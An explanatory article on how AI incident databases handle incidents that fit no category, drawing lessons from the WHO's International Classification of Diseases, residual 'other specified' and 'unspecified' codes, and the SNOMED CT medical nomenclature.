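# "Other" categories in AI incident taxonomies and what the classification of diseases teaches about them

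## Classifications, nomenclatures and records of AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or, on some definitions, came close to causing it. Several organisations collect reports of incidents in public databases so that engineers and regulators can learn from past failures and researchers can count them. Counting requires categories, but some incidents fit none of the available ones. Medical statisticians have faced the same problem for about 150 years. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains their main tool, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which sorts illnesses and causes of death into a limited number of categories and has special codes for the rest. It is unclear whether AI incident databases should copy this arrangement, and there are at least two serious alternatives.

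A case from November 2026 shows the difficulty. The Medical Chamber of Slovenia warned the public about a Facebook video in which a Slovenian surgeon appears to recommend Detoxil Water, a supposed remedy for parasites. The surgeon has no connection to the product, and someone had used AI to change what he said in real footage. According to the Chamber, unknown advertisers have done the same to Slovenian doctors many times. The public AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1819.

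A coder (the person or program that assigns categories to a record) might have to file the video under one of four kinds of harm. These come from the 2024 definition of an AI incident by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists them: harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. None of these headings mentions impersonation, damage to reputation or the deception of customers. The Chamber warned that such adverts endanger health, but it reported no injured patient.

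The coder has three options. The first is to force the case into a near category. The OECD's own incident monitor did roughly this with some very similar adverts, which used AI to fake an actress's voice and image and sell false medical cures. In a machine-written note, the monitor's software classified them as both a violation of rights and harm to communities. This is defensible, since misusing a person's image may well breach a right. But a reader who later looks up the number of rights violations will not know that the count includes fake adverts as well as, say, wrongful arrests.

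The coder could instead mark the video "other" if the list had such a heading, though the OECD's does not. That would keep a poorly fitting case out of the named categories but record almost nothing about the video. Or the coder could create a new code, perhaps "impersonation of a professional in advertising". It would fit the video perfectly, but it would lengthen the list and leave earlier cases of the same kind under their old codes until somebody recoded them. The coder would also have to decide whether the actress needs a code.

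### Lists for counting and lists for naming

A statistical classification is a fixed set of categories that covers every case once and is used for counting. Statistical offices, for example, use the international list of occupations to count jobs. The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) require the categories at each level of a classification to be mutually exclusive, so that no case belongs in two, and jointly exhaustive, so that every case belongs in at least one.

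Both rules are needed to make the totals come out right. Suppose 200 commuters tell a survey office how they get to work. When both rules hold, the counts add up to 200 and the percentages to 100. If 30 people cycle to the station and the office enters them under both "bicycle" and "train", the total rises to 230. If the list has no category for the 10 people who walk, the total falls to 190, and the share of drivers looks larger than it is. The categories must form what set theory calls a partition, meaning that no two overlap and together they cover the whole population. The rules apply only within one scheme, so the office can also sort the same 200 people by age. But the adverts with the fake actress break the first rule, because they went under two kinds of harm in the same list.

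A nomenclature describes concepts by giving each known one its own name or code. A birdwatcher's checklist is a nomenclature because each species has its own line, however rare it is. WHO's *International Classification of Diseases* (2010), the instruction manual for the tenth revision, distinguishes nomenclatures from classifications by how they group conditions. A nomenclature must have a separate title for each known condition, while a classification may put several related conditions under one. For instance, coders using the ICD-10 enter several distinct kinds of abnormally fast heartbeat under the single code for supraventricular tachycardia, whereas a nomenclature would give each kind its own code. The United Nations glossary acknowledges that people often use the two words interchangeably, which is unfortunate because the two kinds of list fail in different ways.

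WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* says that users of medical terminologies, which are close relatives of nomenclatures, can report only the items that somebody has already defined. A classification can also take in undefined items, under an "other" category, though it may lose the details that describe them.

### What the residual is for

A residual category holds cases that belong under a heading but to none of its named subdivisions. In the occupations list, the heading "Health Professionals" includes a group titled "Health Professionals not Elsewhere Classified". Some lists don't need a residual category. Age bands of 0–17, 18–64 and 65 and over cover every case because the possible ages are known in advance.

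A classification can cover diseases or AI failures that nobody has foreseen if it names the kinds that matter most and adds a residual category, defined as everything under the heading that the named categories leave out. The residual category makes the list exhaustive by construction. Trying to name every kind of case instead produces a list that keeps growing and still misses new ones. Categories wide enough to fit everything, such as "harm to people" and "harm to anything else", are too broad to be useful. WHO argues similarly for diseases, deriving residual categories from the requirement that every condition have a place in a limited list, and adds that these categories should hold as few conditions as possible.

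A case can end up in the residual for two reasons. "Other specified" is for cases that the record describes well but that have no category of their own. "Unspecified" is for cases whose record contains too little information to choose a category. In the commuting survey, the answer "by kayak" goes to other specified, and "it takes me forty minutes" goes to unspecified.

The surgeon's video would be "other specified", since the record is detailed but the OECD's list has no heading for it. Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database is an example of an "unspecified" case. On 9 November 2026 a self-driving bus in the Japanese city of Toyooka swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. The city gave the cause as unknown, pending an investigation, so a coder working from a list of technical causes would have very little information to use. The two kinds of case need different remedies.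 Enough cases like the kayaks justify a new category. Revising the list will not help with the forty minutes, which need a better question, or with the bus, which needs a finished investigation.

The UN Statistics Division prefers to keep vague answers out of the residual category. It advises coding them at the most detailed level of the hierarchy that the answer supports, so "public transport" is coded as public transport, without guessing whether it was a bus or a train. The disagreement with WHO is smaller than it seems, because the ICD-10's "unspecified" codes mostly mean the same as the heading above them.

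### Three collections of incidents

Three broad public databases collect AI incidents, and they disagree somewhat about what an incident is.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which was set up to advance it. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors curate the entries. Each incident is based on one or more published reports by third parties. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the editors' working definition of an incident: an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, the editors don't have to prove what happened. Near harms include events such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Harms that have not yet occurred or been detected go into a separate class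 called "issues".

When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AIID held a little over 750 incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new ones from May through July 2026, and by mid-November the incident numbers had reached 1,828.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on automated processing of news articles from a database called Event Registry. In September 2026, the monitor held more than 17,000 entries, which included both incidents and hazards. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the four harms on its list. Events that could have led to harm but did not are classed as "hazards".

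The third collection is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, which the initiative of the same name compiles from public reports and submissions from the public. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers sudden events that have come to public attention, amount to some kind of crisis, emergency, loss or disruption, and have done harm or could do so. The word "sudden" is hard to apply to some cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, and Paeth and colleagues point out that it is hard to establish when the harm began or whether it has ended.

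These differences affect which events count as incidents. If the Toyooka bus had stopped just short of the wall, the AIID's editors could still have listed it as an incident, but the OECD would have had to call it a hazard. The differences also make the totals hard to compare. The OECD's total is roughly nine times the AIID's, and much of that gap is probably due to how each database collects incidents. Even within one database, a rising count is hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm.

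The OECD's four harms serve both as a list of categories and as the test of whether an event is an incident at all. The list is exhaustive only because an event that fits none of the four headings does not count as an incident. Such an event is left out unless a coder stretches a heading to include it, as happened with the actress. The AIID's definition names no closed list of harms beyond the very broad "people, property, or the environment", so it covers more kinds of event, and any detailed list of categories later applied to them will leave more events for a residual category.

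### Can one list do the job?

"Taxonomy" is a loose term in work on AI incidents. In the AIID, it covers any scheme of fields and categories that people apply to the incident records, even one that would not qualify as a statistical classification. Sidhu and colleagues, who surveyed the definitions and taxonomies now in use, leave open whether incident taxonomies can be mutually exclusive and exhaustive "without becoming too coarse to be informative". They also worry about change over time. Under a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall into "other", and continually revising the taxonomy to prevent this would break comparisons between years.

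Any list of categories becomes exhaustive when its author adds "other" at the bottom, and exclusive when its author adds a rule for ties, such as "choose the most severe harm". Making the list informative is harder. A list can be uninformative because its categories are too broad, or because they are precise but most cases fall in "other". The second problem can be measured by the residual share, the fraction of all coded cases that fall in residual categories. Few readers will mind a residual share of 3%, but at 60% the precision of the remaining categories is of little use, and it becomes urgent to know what kinds of incidents are in "other".

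There are three views of what the databases should do. The first is that they should follow the ICD and group incidents into a manageable number of categories, with explicit "other specified" and "unspecified" codes for the rest. The second is that they should use a nomenclature, in which each distinct kind of incident has its own code and incidents are grouped only when somebody wants a count. The third is that they should apply several taxonomies to the same records instead of relying on a single list, as in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), where language models classify the AIID's reports along five taxonomies.

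## The case for grouped categories with explicit residuals

The argument for copying the ICD comes from people who had to count deaths using poor records. In the seventeenth century John Graunt wanted to know what share of London children died before age six, but the city's published lists of deaths gave no ages. He added up the deaths under headings that mostly concerned small children, such as "rickets" and "teeth and worms", plus half of the deaths from smallpox, measles and a few other causes. His estimate was 36%. According to WHO's *International statistical classification of diseases and related health problems* (2019), the sixth edition of the ICD-10's instruction manual, later evidence suggests that it was a good one. So crude categories can produce a useful count if people know roughly what each one contains.

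### From Farr's list to the ICD

William Farr became the first medical statistician of the General Register Office of England and Wales, which opened in 1837. Public offices were still using a classification of diseases from 1785 that nobody had updated. In the Office's first annual report, Farr complained that the same disease often had three or four names, and that each name could mean several diseases. He wanted a uniform list without delay, "however imperfect", and thought it mattered as much to the study of deaths as weights and measures do to physics.

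In 1853 an international congress of statisticians asked Farr and Marc d'Espine, of Geneva, to draw up a uniform classification of causes of death. Two years later they submitted separate lists. D'Espine had grouped diseases by their nature, such as gouty or herpetic. Farr had made separate groups for epidemic diseases, general diseases, developmental diseases and the results of violence, and had arranged the rest by the part of the body affected. The congress adopted a compromise list of 139 headings, which statisticians later revised on Farr's model. The ICD's chapters still follow his arrangement. WHO admits that it is "in some ways arbitrary" but considers it more useful for epidemiology than any alternative tested so far.

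The ICD descends directly from a list by Jacques Bertillon, the chief statistician of Paris, that the International Statistical Institute adopted in 1893. The list came in three lengths, with 44, 99 and 161 titles, so a statistical office could choose how much detail to report. In 1900 delegates from 26 countries agreed on a revised list of 179 groups. The ICD-10 has more than 2,000 categories even at the level that countries must report to WHO, and the ICD-11 has about 15,000 entries across its levels of detail. Even so, the ICD-11 groups many conditions together. WHO's index to it contains more than 120,000 clinical terms, about eight per entry, though some are synonyms.

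Farr wrote in 1856 that a physician, a pathologist and a jurist may each classify causes of death in whatever way best helps their own inquiries. The case for grouping is strongest for people who need totals.

### Which conditions get their own category

Under WHO's general principles, a disease gets its own category if it is frequent or particularly important to public health. Other diseases share categories with "separate but related conditions". Elsewhere in the manual, WHO also mentions severity and whether public health measures can do anything about the disease. That is presumably why plague still has its own category, although very few people catch it.

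Frequency matters in choosing which categories to name. Suppose a city records 1,000 cases of illness from 50 diseases in a year, and the ten most common diseases account for 900. A table that names those ten and groups the rest under "other" would leave only 10% of cases in the residual. Naming the remaining 40 diseases would eliminate the residual, but each new line would hold an average of 2.5 cases.

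Such small numbers are nearly useless for spotting trends. If cases occur independently, a yearly count with an average of *N* typically differs from that average by about √*N*. That is 1.6 cases, or 63%, for an average of 2.5, and 10 cases, or 10%, for the 40 rare diseases together, which average 100. A rise from two cases to four in one rare disease therefore means very little, while a rise from 100 to 150 in the whole group deserves an investigation. WHO gives a similar warning to countries with small populations and advises them to use broader groups or combine several years of data.

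With fewer than 2,000 incidents, the AI Incident Database has the same problem of small counts as a very small country. The random variation in a count may be even larger than its square root, because AI incidents are often not independent. For example, one group of fraudsters can produce dozens of fake adverts in a month.

Putting all 40 rare diseases under "other" would make the count hard to interpret. A rise in "other" could come from any of the 40, and no doctor or official is responsible for "other". The category's contents also depend on the rest of the list. If the city gives one of the 40 diseases its own line next year, "other" will shrink even if just as many people fall ill.

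WHO's rule that residual categories should be small applies to the number of conditions in them, not the number of cases. In the example, "other" holds 80% of the diseases but only 10% of the cases. WHO would want the city to sort most of the 40 diseases into related groups, such as "rare infections of the skin", and leave only the remainder in "other". The share of cases probably matters more to someone reading the statistics.

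WHO lists five considerations for deciding whether a condition qualifies for its own category in the ICD-11. Three are how often the condition appears in coded data, whether medical specialists can show that it is a distinct disease, and what level of detail is useful in death statistics or primary care. The other two are continuity, which means preserving the detail the ICD already has, and parsimony, which means keeping the list for compulsory international reporting short. Continuity and parsimony often conflict, because shortening a list removes some of its detail. WHO does not weight the five considerations, so the decision requires judgement.

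For an office that wants its own short list, WHO recommends a test run to count the cases in every three-character category before deciding which categories to merge and which to divide. By this method, an incident database would give fake medical adverts their own category if there were enough of them. A rare kind of failure that could kill many people would need its own category because of its severity, however few cases the test run found.

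### How coders arrive at one code

The ICD-10 is a tree with four main levels. The NHS's *Intestinal infectious diseases*, an online copy of one part of it, shows how the levels fit together. Chapter I, which covers certain infectious and parasitic diseases, contains a block of intestinal infections numbered A00 to A09. Within the block, the three-character category A04 is "Other bacterial intestinal infections". A fourth character, after the point, narrows the category, so A04.5 means an intestinal infection with the bacterium *Campylobacter*.

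Each three-character category has room for ten subdivisions, numbered .0 to .9. The ending .8 usually means "other specified" and .9 usually means "unspecified", which leaves eight for named conditions. Category A03, for dysentery caused by *Shigella* bacteria, uses four of those eight, one for each of four species. A03.8 is for other shigellosis and A03.9 is for shigellosis of an unspecified kind. The viral infections in A08 are an exception, with "unspecified" at A08.4 and "other specified" at A08.5.

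A tree like this can still have more than one place for the same case. A gut infection, for example, could reasonably go in the chapter on infections or the chapter on the digestive system. WHO settles most such conflicts by giving chapters for special groups, such as infections, injuries and pregnancy, priority over chapters for parts of the body.

Notes in the list settle smaller conflicts. An exclusion note names a condition that a coder might expect to find under a heading and gives its correct code. For example, *Escherichia coli* often spreads through food, so an exclusion note under A05, the category for bacterial food poisoning, directs coders to A04 for *E. coli*. Inclusion notes give examples of what belongs under a heading. The one under A03.9 contains "Bacillary dysentery NOS" (not otherwise specified).

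In practice, coders start by looking up the doctor's words in an alphabetical index, which gives a code, and then check that code against the notes in the main list. The index is much of the reason two coders in different countries can choose the same code even if they don't agree on a theory of disease.

Some diagnoses still fit two categories. Tuberculous meningitis is both a form of tuberculosis and a disease of the nervous system, so the ICD-10 has two codes for it. The code for the underlying disease carries a dagger (†) and the code for its local effect carries an asterisk (*). Coders must always use the dagger code and can add the asterisk code. A statistician can therefore count each patient once by the dagger code and still find the meningitis cases. An incident database could likewise give the adverts with the fake actress one primary harm, used for the totals, and an optional second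 harm.

The index can also make vague records look specific. When doctors use a short name for the most common form of a disease, the ICD often files the short name under that form. Doctors who write "mitral stenosis", a narrowing of a heart valve, commonly mean the kind that rheumatic fever causes, so the ICD-10 files the term under rheumatic disease. Until the eighth revision, coders assumed that an aortic aneurysm was due to syphilis unless the record gave another cause. WHO warns that some cases in an apparently specific category come from records that were not specific. A small "unspecified" count can therefore result from careful records or from many assumptions in the index.

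In ICD-11 codes, WHO reserves the ending Y for "other specified" and Z for "unspecified", with F and G as substitutes in a few crowded chapters. Each character after the point can be any digit or any letter except O and I, so reserving Y and Z leaves 32 of the 34 possible values for named conditions. WHO says that residuals should exist only where they are meaningful. If a condition must be either congenital or acquired, an "other" code would have nothing to cover, but the list still needs an "unspecified" code for records that lack this information.

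### Three patients with the same bacterium

*E. coli* is a common gut bacterium, and some types cause illness. *1A03 Intestinal infections due to Escherichia coli*, a page on Find-A-Code, a commercial site that reproduces the ICD-11, lists six subdivisions of the category, four named types and two residuals. Three invented patients can serve as examples.

The first patient is a six-year-old boy with bloody diarrhoea. The laboratory finds enterohaemorrhagic *E. coli* in his stool. This type has its own code, 1A03.3, which the coder enters.

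The second is a woman who has had diarrhoea since returning from a holiday. The laboratory identifies enteroaggregative *E. coli*. Medical researchers know this type well and the record is clear, but the ICD-11 has no separate code for it. Find-A-Code lists the exact words of the laboratory report as a synonym under *1A03.Y Intestinal infections due to other specified Escherichia coli*, so the coder assigns her that code.

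The third patient is a man whose discharge letter says only "E. coli enteritis". Nobody recorded the type, and perhaps nobody tested for it. Find-A-Code's *1A03.Z Intestinal infections due to Escherichia coli, unspecified* lists that phrase, followed by "not otherwise specified", as a synonym, so his code is 1A03.Z.

The coder usually couldn't guess from symptoms which type of *E. coli* infection the man has. CISMeF, a French medical catalogue, reproduces the ICD-11's definitions in *Enteropathogenic Escherichia coli infection* and *Enterotoxigenic Escherichia coli infection*, and both describe acute watery diarrhoea. Doctors confirm either diagnosis by finding the particular type of bacterium in a stool sample.

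The ICD-10 gives the woman and the man the same code, A04.4, "Other intestinal Escherichia coli infections". Its inclusion note lists "Escherichia coli enteritis NOS". A04 has no room for separate codes because it also covers *Campylobacter* and several other bacteria, and all ten of its endings are taken. In the ICD-11, *E. coli* has its own category, with room for both residuals.

The split is useful once there are many patients. Suppose that a region's hospitals code 200 intestinal *E. coli* infections in a year, with these invented results:

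| ICD-11 code | Type of *E. coli* | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1A03.0 | Enteropathogenic | 20 |
| 1A03.1 | Enterotoxigenic | 50 |
| 1A03.2 | Enteroinvasive | 10 |
| 1A03.3 | Enterohaemorrhagic | 40 |
| 1A03.Y | Other specified | 15 |
| 1A03.Z | Unspecified | 65 |
| 1A03 | All types | 200 |

Residual categories hold 80 of the 200 cases, or 40%, but a revision of the list could move only the 15 cases in 1A03.Y.

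At least 40 of the 200 patients had the enterohaemorrhagic type. Any of the 65 "unspecified" patients might also have had it, but the 15 "other specified" patients did not, because their records list a different type. If the coders made no mistakes, the true number therefore lies between 40 and 105. In general, if a named category has *n* cases and a neighbouring "unspecified" category has *U* cases, the true number lies between *n* and *n* + *U*. With a single undivided residual, as in the ICD-10, the *S* "other specified" cases might also belong to the named category, so the upper limit would be *n* + *U* + *S*, or 120 in this example.

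Narrowing the range by dividing the 65 in proportion to the known types would probably give too high a count of enterohaemorrhagic cases. They make up 40 of the 135 cases of known type, or about 30%, so this method would add 19 and give a total of 59. But doctors are more likely to ask for a detailed test when they see blood, so the patients without a recorded type are probably not a random sample of all patients.

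### Many small residuals instead of one large one

The residuals in the example so far have all been under *E. coli*, but the same pair appears at higher levels of the tree, where records with less detail are coded. Find-A-Code's *6C48 Disorders due to use of caffeine* also lists the codes for neighbouring infections. If a record names a bacterium that has no category, the coder can use 1A0Y, for other specified bacterial intestinal infections. If the doctor wrote only that the infection was bacterial, the code is 1A0Z. If the doctor did not know what kind of organism was responsible, the code is 1A40.Z, for infectious gastroenteritis without a specified agent.

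In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of how classifications work in practice, Bowker and Star describe this spreading of residuals as one way the makers of the ICD have coped with cases they did not know where to put. In Paris in the mid-nineteenth century, more than 10% of causes of death were simply "other causes". The makers of the international list never got rid of such cases, but distributed them throughout the list. Bowker and Star find it hard to imagine a time when nobody would need a place for such cases.

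Spreading the residual categories across the groups preserves information. With a single "other" for all infections, the woman with the unusual *E. coli* would be counted with unusual cases of plague and whooping cough. Under 1A03.Y she still counts towards the totals for *E. coli*, for bacterial infections of the gut and for infections as a whole. Someone tracking whether *E. coli* is becoming more common can use the figure of 200 and ignore how it breaks down, although it will miss some cases. If the same hospitals also coded 90 cases to 1A0Z, as bacterial infections of no stated kind, the true *E. coli* total could be as high as 290. Those 90 cases would also widen the range for the enterohaemorrhagic type.

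Bowker and Star describe a table from Berlin around 1900, when doctors were reluctant to report much about their patients' illnesses. It listed 1,571 cases of acute bronchitis, 225 of chronic bronchitis and 12,844 of bronchitis with no further description. About 88% of the cases were unspecified, so the table can't be used to compare acute with chronic bronchitis, but it still records more than 14,000 cases of bronchitis. If the city had put every vague diagnosis into a single residual category, the 12,844 cases would have been indistinguishable from the rest.

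At the first revision, the committee also kept some vague categories to make the statistics look more credible. American representatives proposed removing "children's convulsions" and a similar category because they were poorly defined. The committee refused, arguing that too many deaths would then go to unknown causes and "this would discredit the statistics". It kept "hemorrhage" for much the same reason, though bleeding can result from many different diseases. These categories made the residual share smaller but gave no more information about why people died. Mortality statisticians now call such codes garbage codes because they are valid but useless as an underlying cause of death.

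Incident databases could repeat this mistake. An editor who dislikes a large "other" category can replace it with vague headings such as "inappropriate output", and the residual share will fall. Spreading the residuals also makes them harder to notice, because twenty residual categories with 2% of cases each attract less attention than one with 40%. A database that follows the ICD should therefore publish the sum of its residuals alongside the separate counts.

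Residual categories are easier to add up in the ICD-11 than in most lists, because software can search for codes that end in Y or Z. That search would miss a few, such as "Other forms of botulism", which has the code 1A11.1, and the residual codes ending in F or G in crowded chapters. A new incident database could avoid such exceptions by storing "other specified" and "unspecified" in a separate field.

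Short published tables can also keep the totals intact. Few readers want 2,000 lines, so WHO supplies condensed lists for mortality. In most chapters, these name the most important causes and end with an item called "Remainder of", followed by the chapter's subject, so every death in the chapter appears somewhere in the table. The condensed lists also include chapter totals as separate lines, so anyone who adds up the whole column will count the same deaths twice. WHO also offers selected lists, which contain only causes of particular interest and mostly have no remainder. They are convenient for monitoring those causes, but readers usually cannot reconstruct a chapter's total from them.

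Statisticians can also use vague codes to judge the quality of the data. The ICD-10 has a chapter for symptoms and abnormal findings that do not amount to a diagnosis. If a large proportion of a country's deaths are coded there, WHO advises checking the figures in the other chapters too. Some of those deaths must belong in the specific chapters, so the counts in those chapters are too low.

Grouping can make individual conditions hard to find. A researcher who wants to study every patient in the region who had enteroaggregative *E. coli* would find 15 records under code 1A03.Y. But that code also covers any other type without its own code, so the researcher would have to open all 15 and read the laboratory reports, which would be impractical with 15,000 records. WHO says that the ICD-10 is "neither intended nor suitable for indexing of distinct clinical entities". In the ICD-11, it has tried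 to reduce the problem by borrowing the method of a nomenclature and giving every listed condition a permanent identifier, including conditions that share a statistical code.

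## The case for one code per concept

If every type of *E. coli* had its own code, the researcher looking for enteroaggregative infections could find them all with one search. Statisticians could still add the types together for their yearly total. The main argument for a nomenclature is that people can combine fine codes later, even for purposes nobody had in mind at the time of coding, but they can't split a coarse code without going back to the original records.

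Here are ten invented incidents, each with a fine code and a coarse one:

| Incident | Fine code | Coarse code |
|---|---|---|
| A fake surgeon recommends a parasite remedy | Fake health professional in an advert | Deception |
| A fake pharmacist recommends slimming pills | Fake health professional in an advert | Deception |
| A fake footballer promotes a betting site | Fake celebrity in an advert | Deception |
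| A cloned voice asks a mother for her son's bail | Fake relative asking for money | Deception |
| A cloned voice tells an accountant to pay a bill | Fake manager asking for money | Deception |
| A chatbot gives the wrong dose of a painkiller | Wrong medical advice | False information |
| A chatbot tells a diabetic to stop taking insulin | Wrong medical advice | False information |
| A chatbot invents a court ruling | Invented legal source | False information |
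| A self-driving car hits a cyclist | Road collision | Accident |
| A delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian | Pavement collision | Accident |

A health ministry might ask how many of these incidents involved medical products or advice. The answer is four, from two fine codes with two cases each. The ministry couldn't get this answer from the coarse counts of five deceptions, three cases of false information and two accidents, because the medical cases make up only part of two categories. The count for "deception" is the sum of the counts for its four fine codes, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1. Someone who knows only the total can't recover those four counts, because 56 different sets of counts add up to 5.

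However, fine codes are useful only for the distinctions they make. The ministry could not use either column to find out how many victims were over 65.

Medical researchers run into the same asymmetry when they translate between the ICD-10 and SNOMED CT, a medical nomenclature with hundreds of thousands of concepts. According to *ICD-10 to SNOMED CT mapping tool* (2026) by the Bennett Institute, a health data group in Oxford, translating from SNOMED CT to the ICD-10 generally works because several concepts can share one ICD-10 code. In the other direction, a single ICD-10 code for asthma could mean current asthma, asthma in remission, exercise-induced asthma or an acute attack. The group usually prefers to build a list of codes from scratch.

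Coarse codes can sometimes be translated. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) publishes a map from ICD-9-CM, an older American version of the ICD, to SNOMED CT. Of 11,848 codes, NLM (2025) matched 62.2% to a single concept, 30.0% to several and 7.8% to none. But even a single match preserves only what the old code meant, so it cannot restore details that the coder left out.

### Why Cimino rejected "not elsewhere classified"

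James Cimino, a medical informatics researcher at Columbia University, set out twelve requirements for medical vocabularies in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998). Most follow from the idea that a code should have one meaning and keep it. He gives the example of "non-A, non-B hepatitis", a diagnosis doctors used before virologists identified the hepatitis C virus. Editors must not rename it "hepatitis C", because some of those patients may have had something else, or delete it, because old records still contain it.

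Cimino also wanted codes to carry no information about a concept's place in the hierarchy, because editors can otherwise run out of codes, as happened with A04 in the ICD-10. He wanted concepts to have more than one parent where necessary, so that hepatorenal syndrome, which is kidney failure in people with severe liver disease, can come under both liver and kidney disease. And he wanted one vocabulary to have several levels of detail, since a general practitioner may need only "diabetes mellitus" while a specialist needs the exact type.

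Cimino objects to "not elsewhere classified" because the term has no definition of its own. It means whatever the rest of the list leaves out, so its meaning changes whenever an editor adds a code. He calls this change "semantic drift".

A hypothetical database records 100 deceptions every year: 40 calls with cloned voices, 30 fake adverts, 20 romance frauds by chatbots and 10 unusual cases. Its editors begin with one named code and add another in each of the next two years.

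| Code | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice calls | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fake adverts | no code | 30 | 30 |
| Romance frauds | no code | no code | 20 |
| Other deception | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| All deception | 100 | 100 | 100 |

"Other deception" has fallen by 83% and fake adverts seem to have begun in 2025, though nothing has changed in the world. A search for "other deception" across all three years finds 100 records. Thirty are fake adverts, all from 2024, and 40 are romance frauds from the first two years. Only the remaining 30 are the unusual cases that the code covers in 2026.

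The bottom row is correct throughout, and anyone who knows which edition of the ICD a coder used can work out what "other" meant at the time. But every later user of the data has to check the edition, and many probably won't.

A nomenclature has a milder version of the problem. In 2024 its coders would have given the general code "deception" to the 60 cases that had no more precise code, and they would have used the general code less as new codes appeared. But "deception" would have kept the same meaning, and a search for it and all its subtypes would have found 100 cases in each year.

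Cimino's objection applies to "other specified" codes but not to "not otherwise specified" codes. A nomenclature doesn't need a residual code for vague records, because the coder can use the general concept.

### How SNOMED CT works

SNOMED CT (Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine Clinical Terms), which gives each concept a permanent number, is the main attempt to build what Cimino described. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, report that more than 80 countries use it and that its December 2025 edition had over 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million descriptions (the names and synonyms that people read) and 1.33 million relationships between concepts.

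The number of concepts in SNOMED CT can't be compared directly with the number of codes in the ICD, because SNOMED CT also covers operations, parts of the body and much else. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies*, which describes a system for combining health records from many countries, counts 112,118 concepts for conditions, about eight times the 14,000 codes in WHO's ICD-10. These concepts cover all but the most exotic diseases, though the system has to take detailed cancer diagnoses from another list.

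Concepts have two kinds of relationships. "Is a" relationships place a concept under one or more broader concepts, and the others describe its features. For example, "laparoscopic emergency appendectomy" has relationships that specify the body part (the appendix), the action (excision), the device (a laparoscope) and the priority (emergency).

Coders can also use these features to describe something that has no ready-made concept, a method called post-coordination. SNOMED International, which owns SNOMED CT, gives the example of histamine intolerance in *SNOMED CT Expressions*. The coder starts from "intolerance to substance" and adds the relationship "associated with" and the value "histamine". If a coder combines "laparoscopic appendectomy" with "priority: emergency", software can work out that the result means the same as the ready-made concept for an emergency laparoscopic appendectomy.

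An incident database could describe the Slovenian surgeon's video in this way, as an impersonation with three features: a doctor, a video and an advert. The actress's case would need only a different value for the person, not a new code. With 20 kinds of person, 5 media and 10 purposes, the editors would maintain 35 values instead of 1,000 ready-made codes. Cimino raised the same problem when he warned against listing every kind of fracture of every bone. The list would be enormous and would include absurdities such as a "compound greenstick fracture of the stapes", a tiny bone in the middle ear.

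SNOMED CT's editors have followed Cimino on residuals. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* bars codes containing "not elsewhere classified" because their meaning would narrow as new codes were added. But SNOMED CT inherited many such codes from older statistical lists. SNOMED International's *Classification Derived Concept* attributes them to a "closed world" view, in which a fixed list must cover every disorder, including known ones it does not name. The editors consider these codes inappropriate for a patient's record. Lee and colleagues counted 9,011 concepts that the editors had withdrawn as "classification-derived" by December 2025. The editors also remove "not otherwise specified" codes, so the man whose letter said only "E. coli enteritis" would get the general concept for that disease.

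Countries still need the ICD for official statistics, so maps connect SNOMED CT to it. According to NLM's *SNOMED CT United States Edition* (2026), the September 2026 American edition maps over 142,000 concepts to ICD-10-CM, the current American version of the ICD. Supporters of nomenclatures promise that detailed codes can be added up in this way, but the process isn't automatic. The Bennett Institute describes the map to WHO's ICD-10 as a semi-automated aid that coders should use together with the patient's record and clinical judgement.

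### What the detail costs

Keeping a nomenclature in order takes constant work. SNOMED International now publishes a new edition every month. Lee and colleagues tabulate the reasons editors gave for withdrawing concepts, and their counts total about 144,000. Duplicates were the largest group, at 38,888, and another 32,800 concepts were ambiguous. So almost half of the withdrawn concepts broke Cimino's rule of one code for each meaning and one meaning for each code. Withdrawing a concept creates more work, because somebody has to link the old code to a suitable replacement so that old records remain usable.

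Searching also becomes harder when one concept has several codes. *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* (Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues, 2026) examined codes from 22 collections of health records after their owners had converted them to a common standard. Even body temperature had several codes. "Temperature" had 1.3 billion records in only two collections, while "body temperature" had 34 million in nine. Others used "oral temperature", "temperature of skin" or "temperature taking". A researcher who searched for just one of these codes would miss most of the collections. Some of the duplication arises because the standard combines SNOMED CT with other vocabularies, but three of these five codes come from SNOMED CT itself.

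Of the 742,337 distinct codes in the study, 36% appeared in only one collection and just 95 appeared in all 22. Some of this variation reflects real differences between countries, which sell different drugs. Diagnosis codes varied least, perhaps because the standard's maintainers had spent the most effort on them.

Doctors use a small part of the available detail most of the time. In English general practice, ten codes make up about 15% of nearly 12 billion entries, according to the Bennett Institute's *What Are the Top 10 Most Frequently Recorded Clinical Codes* (2026). The most common one records that somebody sent the patient a text message. NLM's *The CORE Problem List Subset of SNOMED CT* (2026) looked at hospitals' lists of patients' main problems and found that 16,874 local terms covered 95% of use at each of the large institutions that supplied data. That is slightly more than the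 number of codes in the ICD-10.

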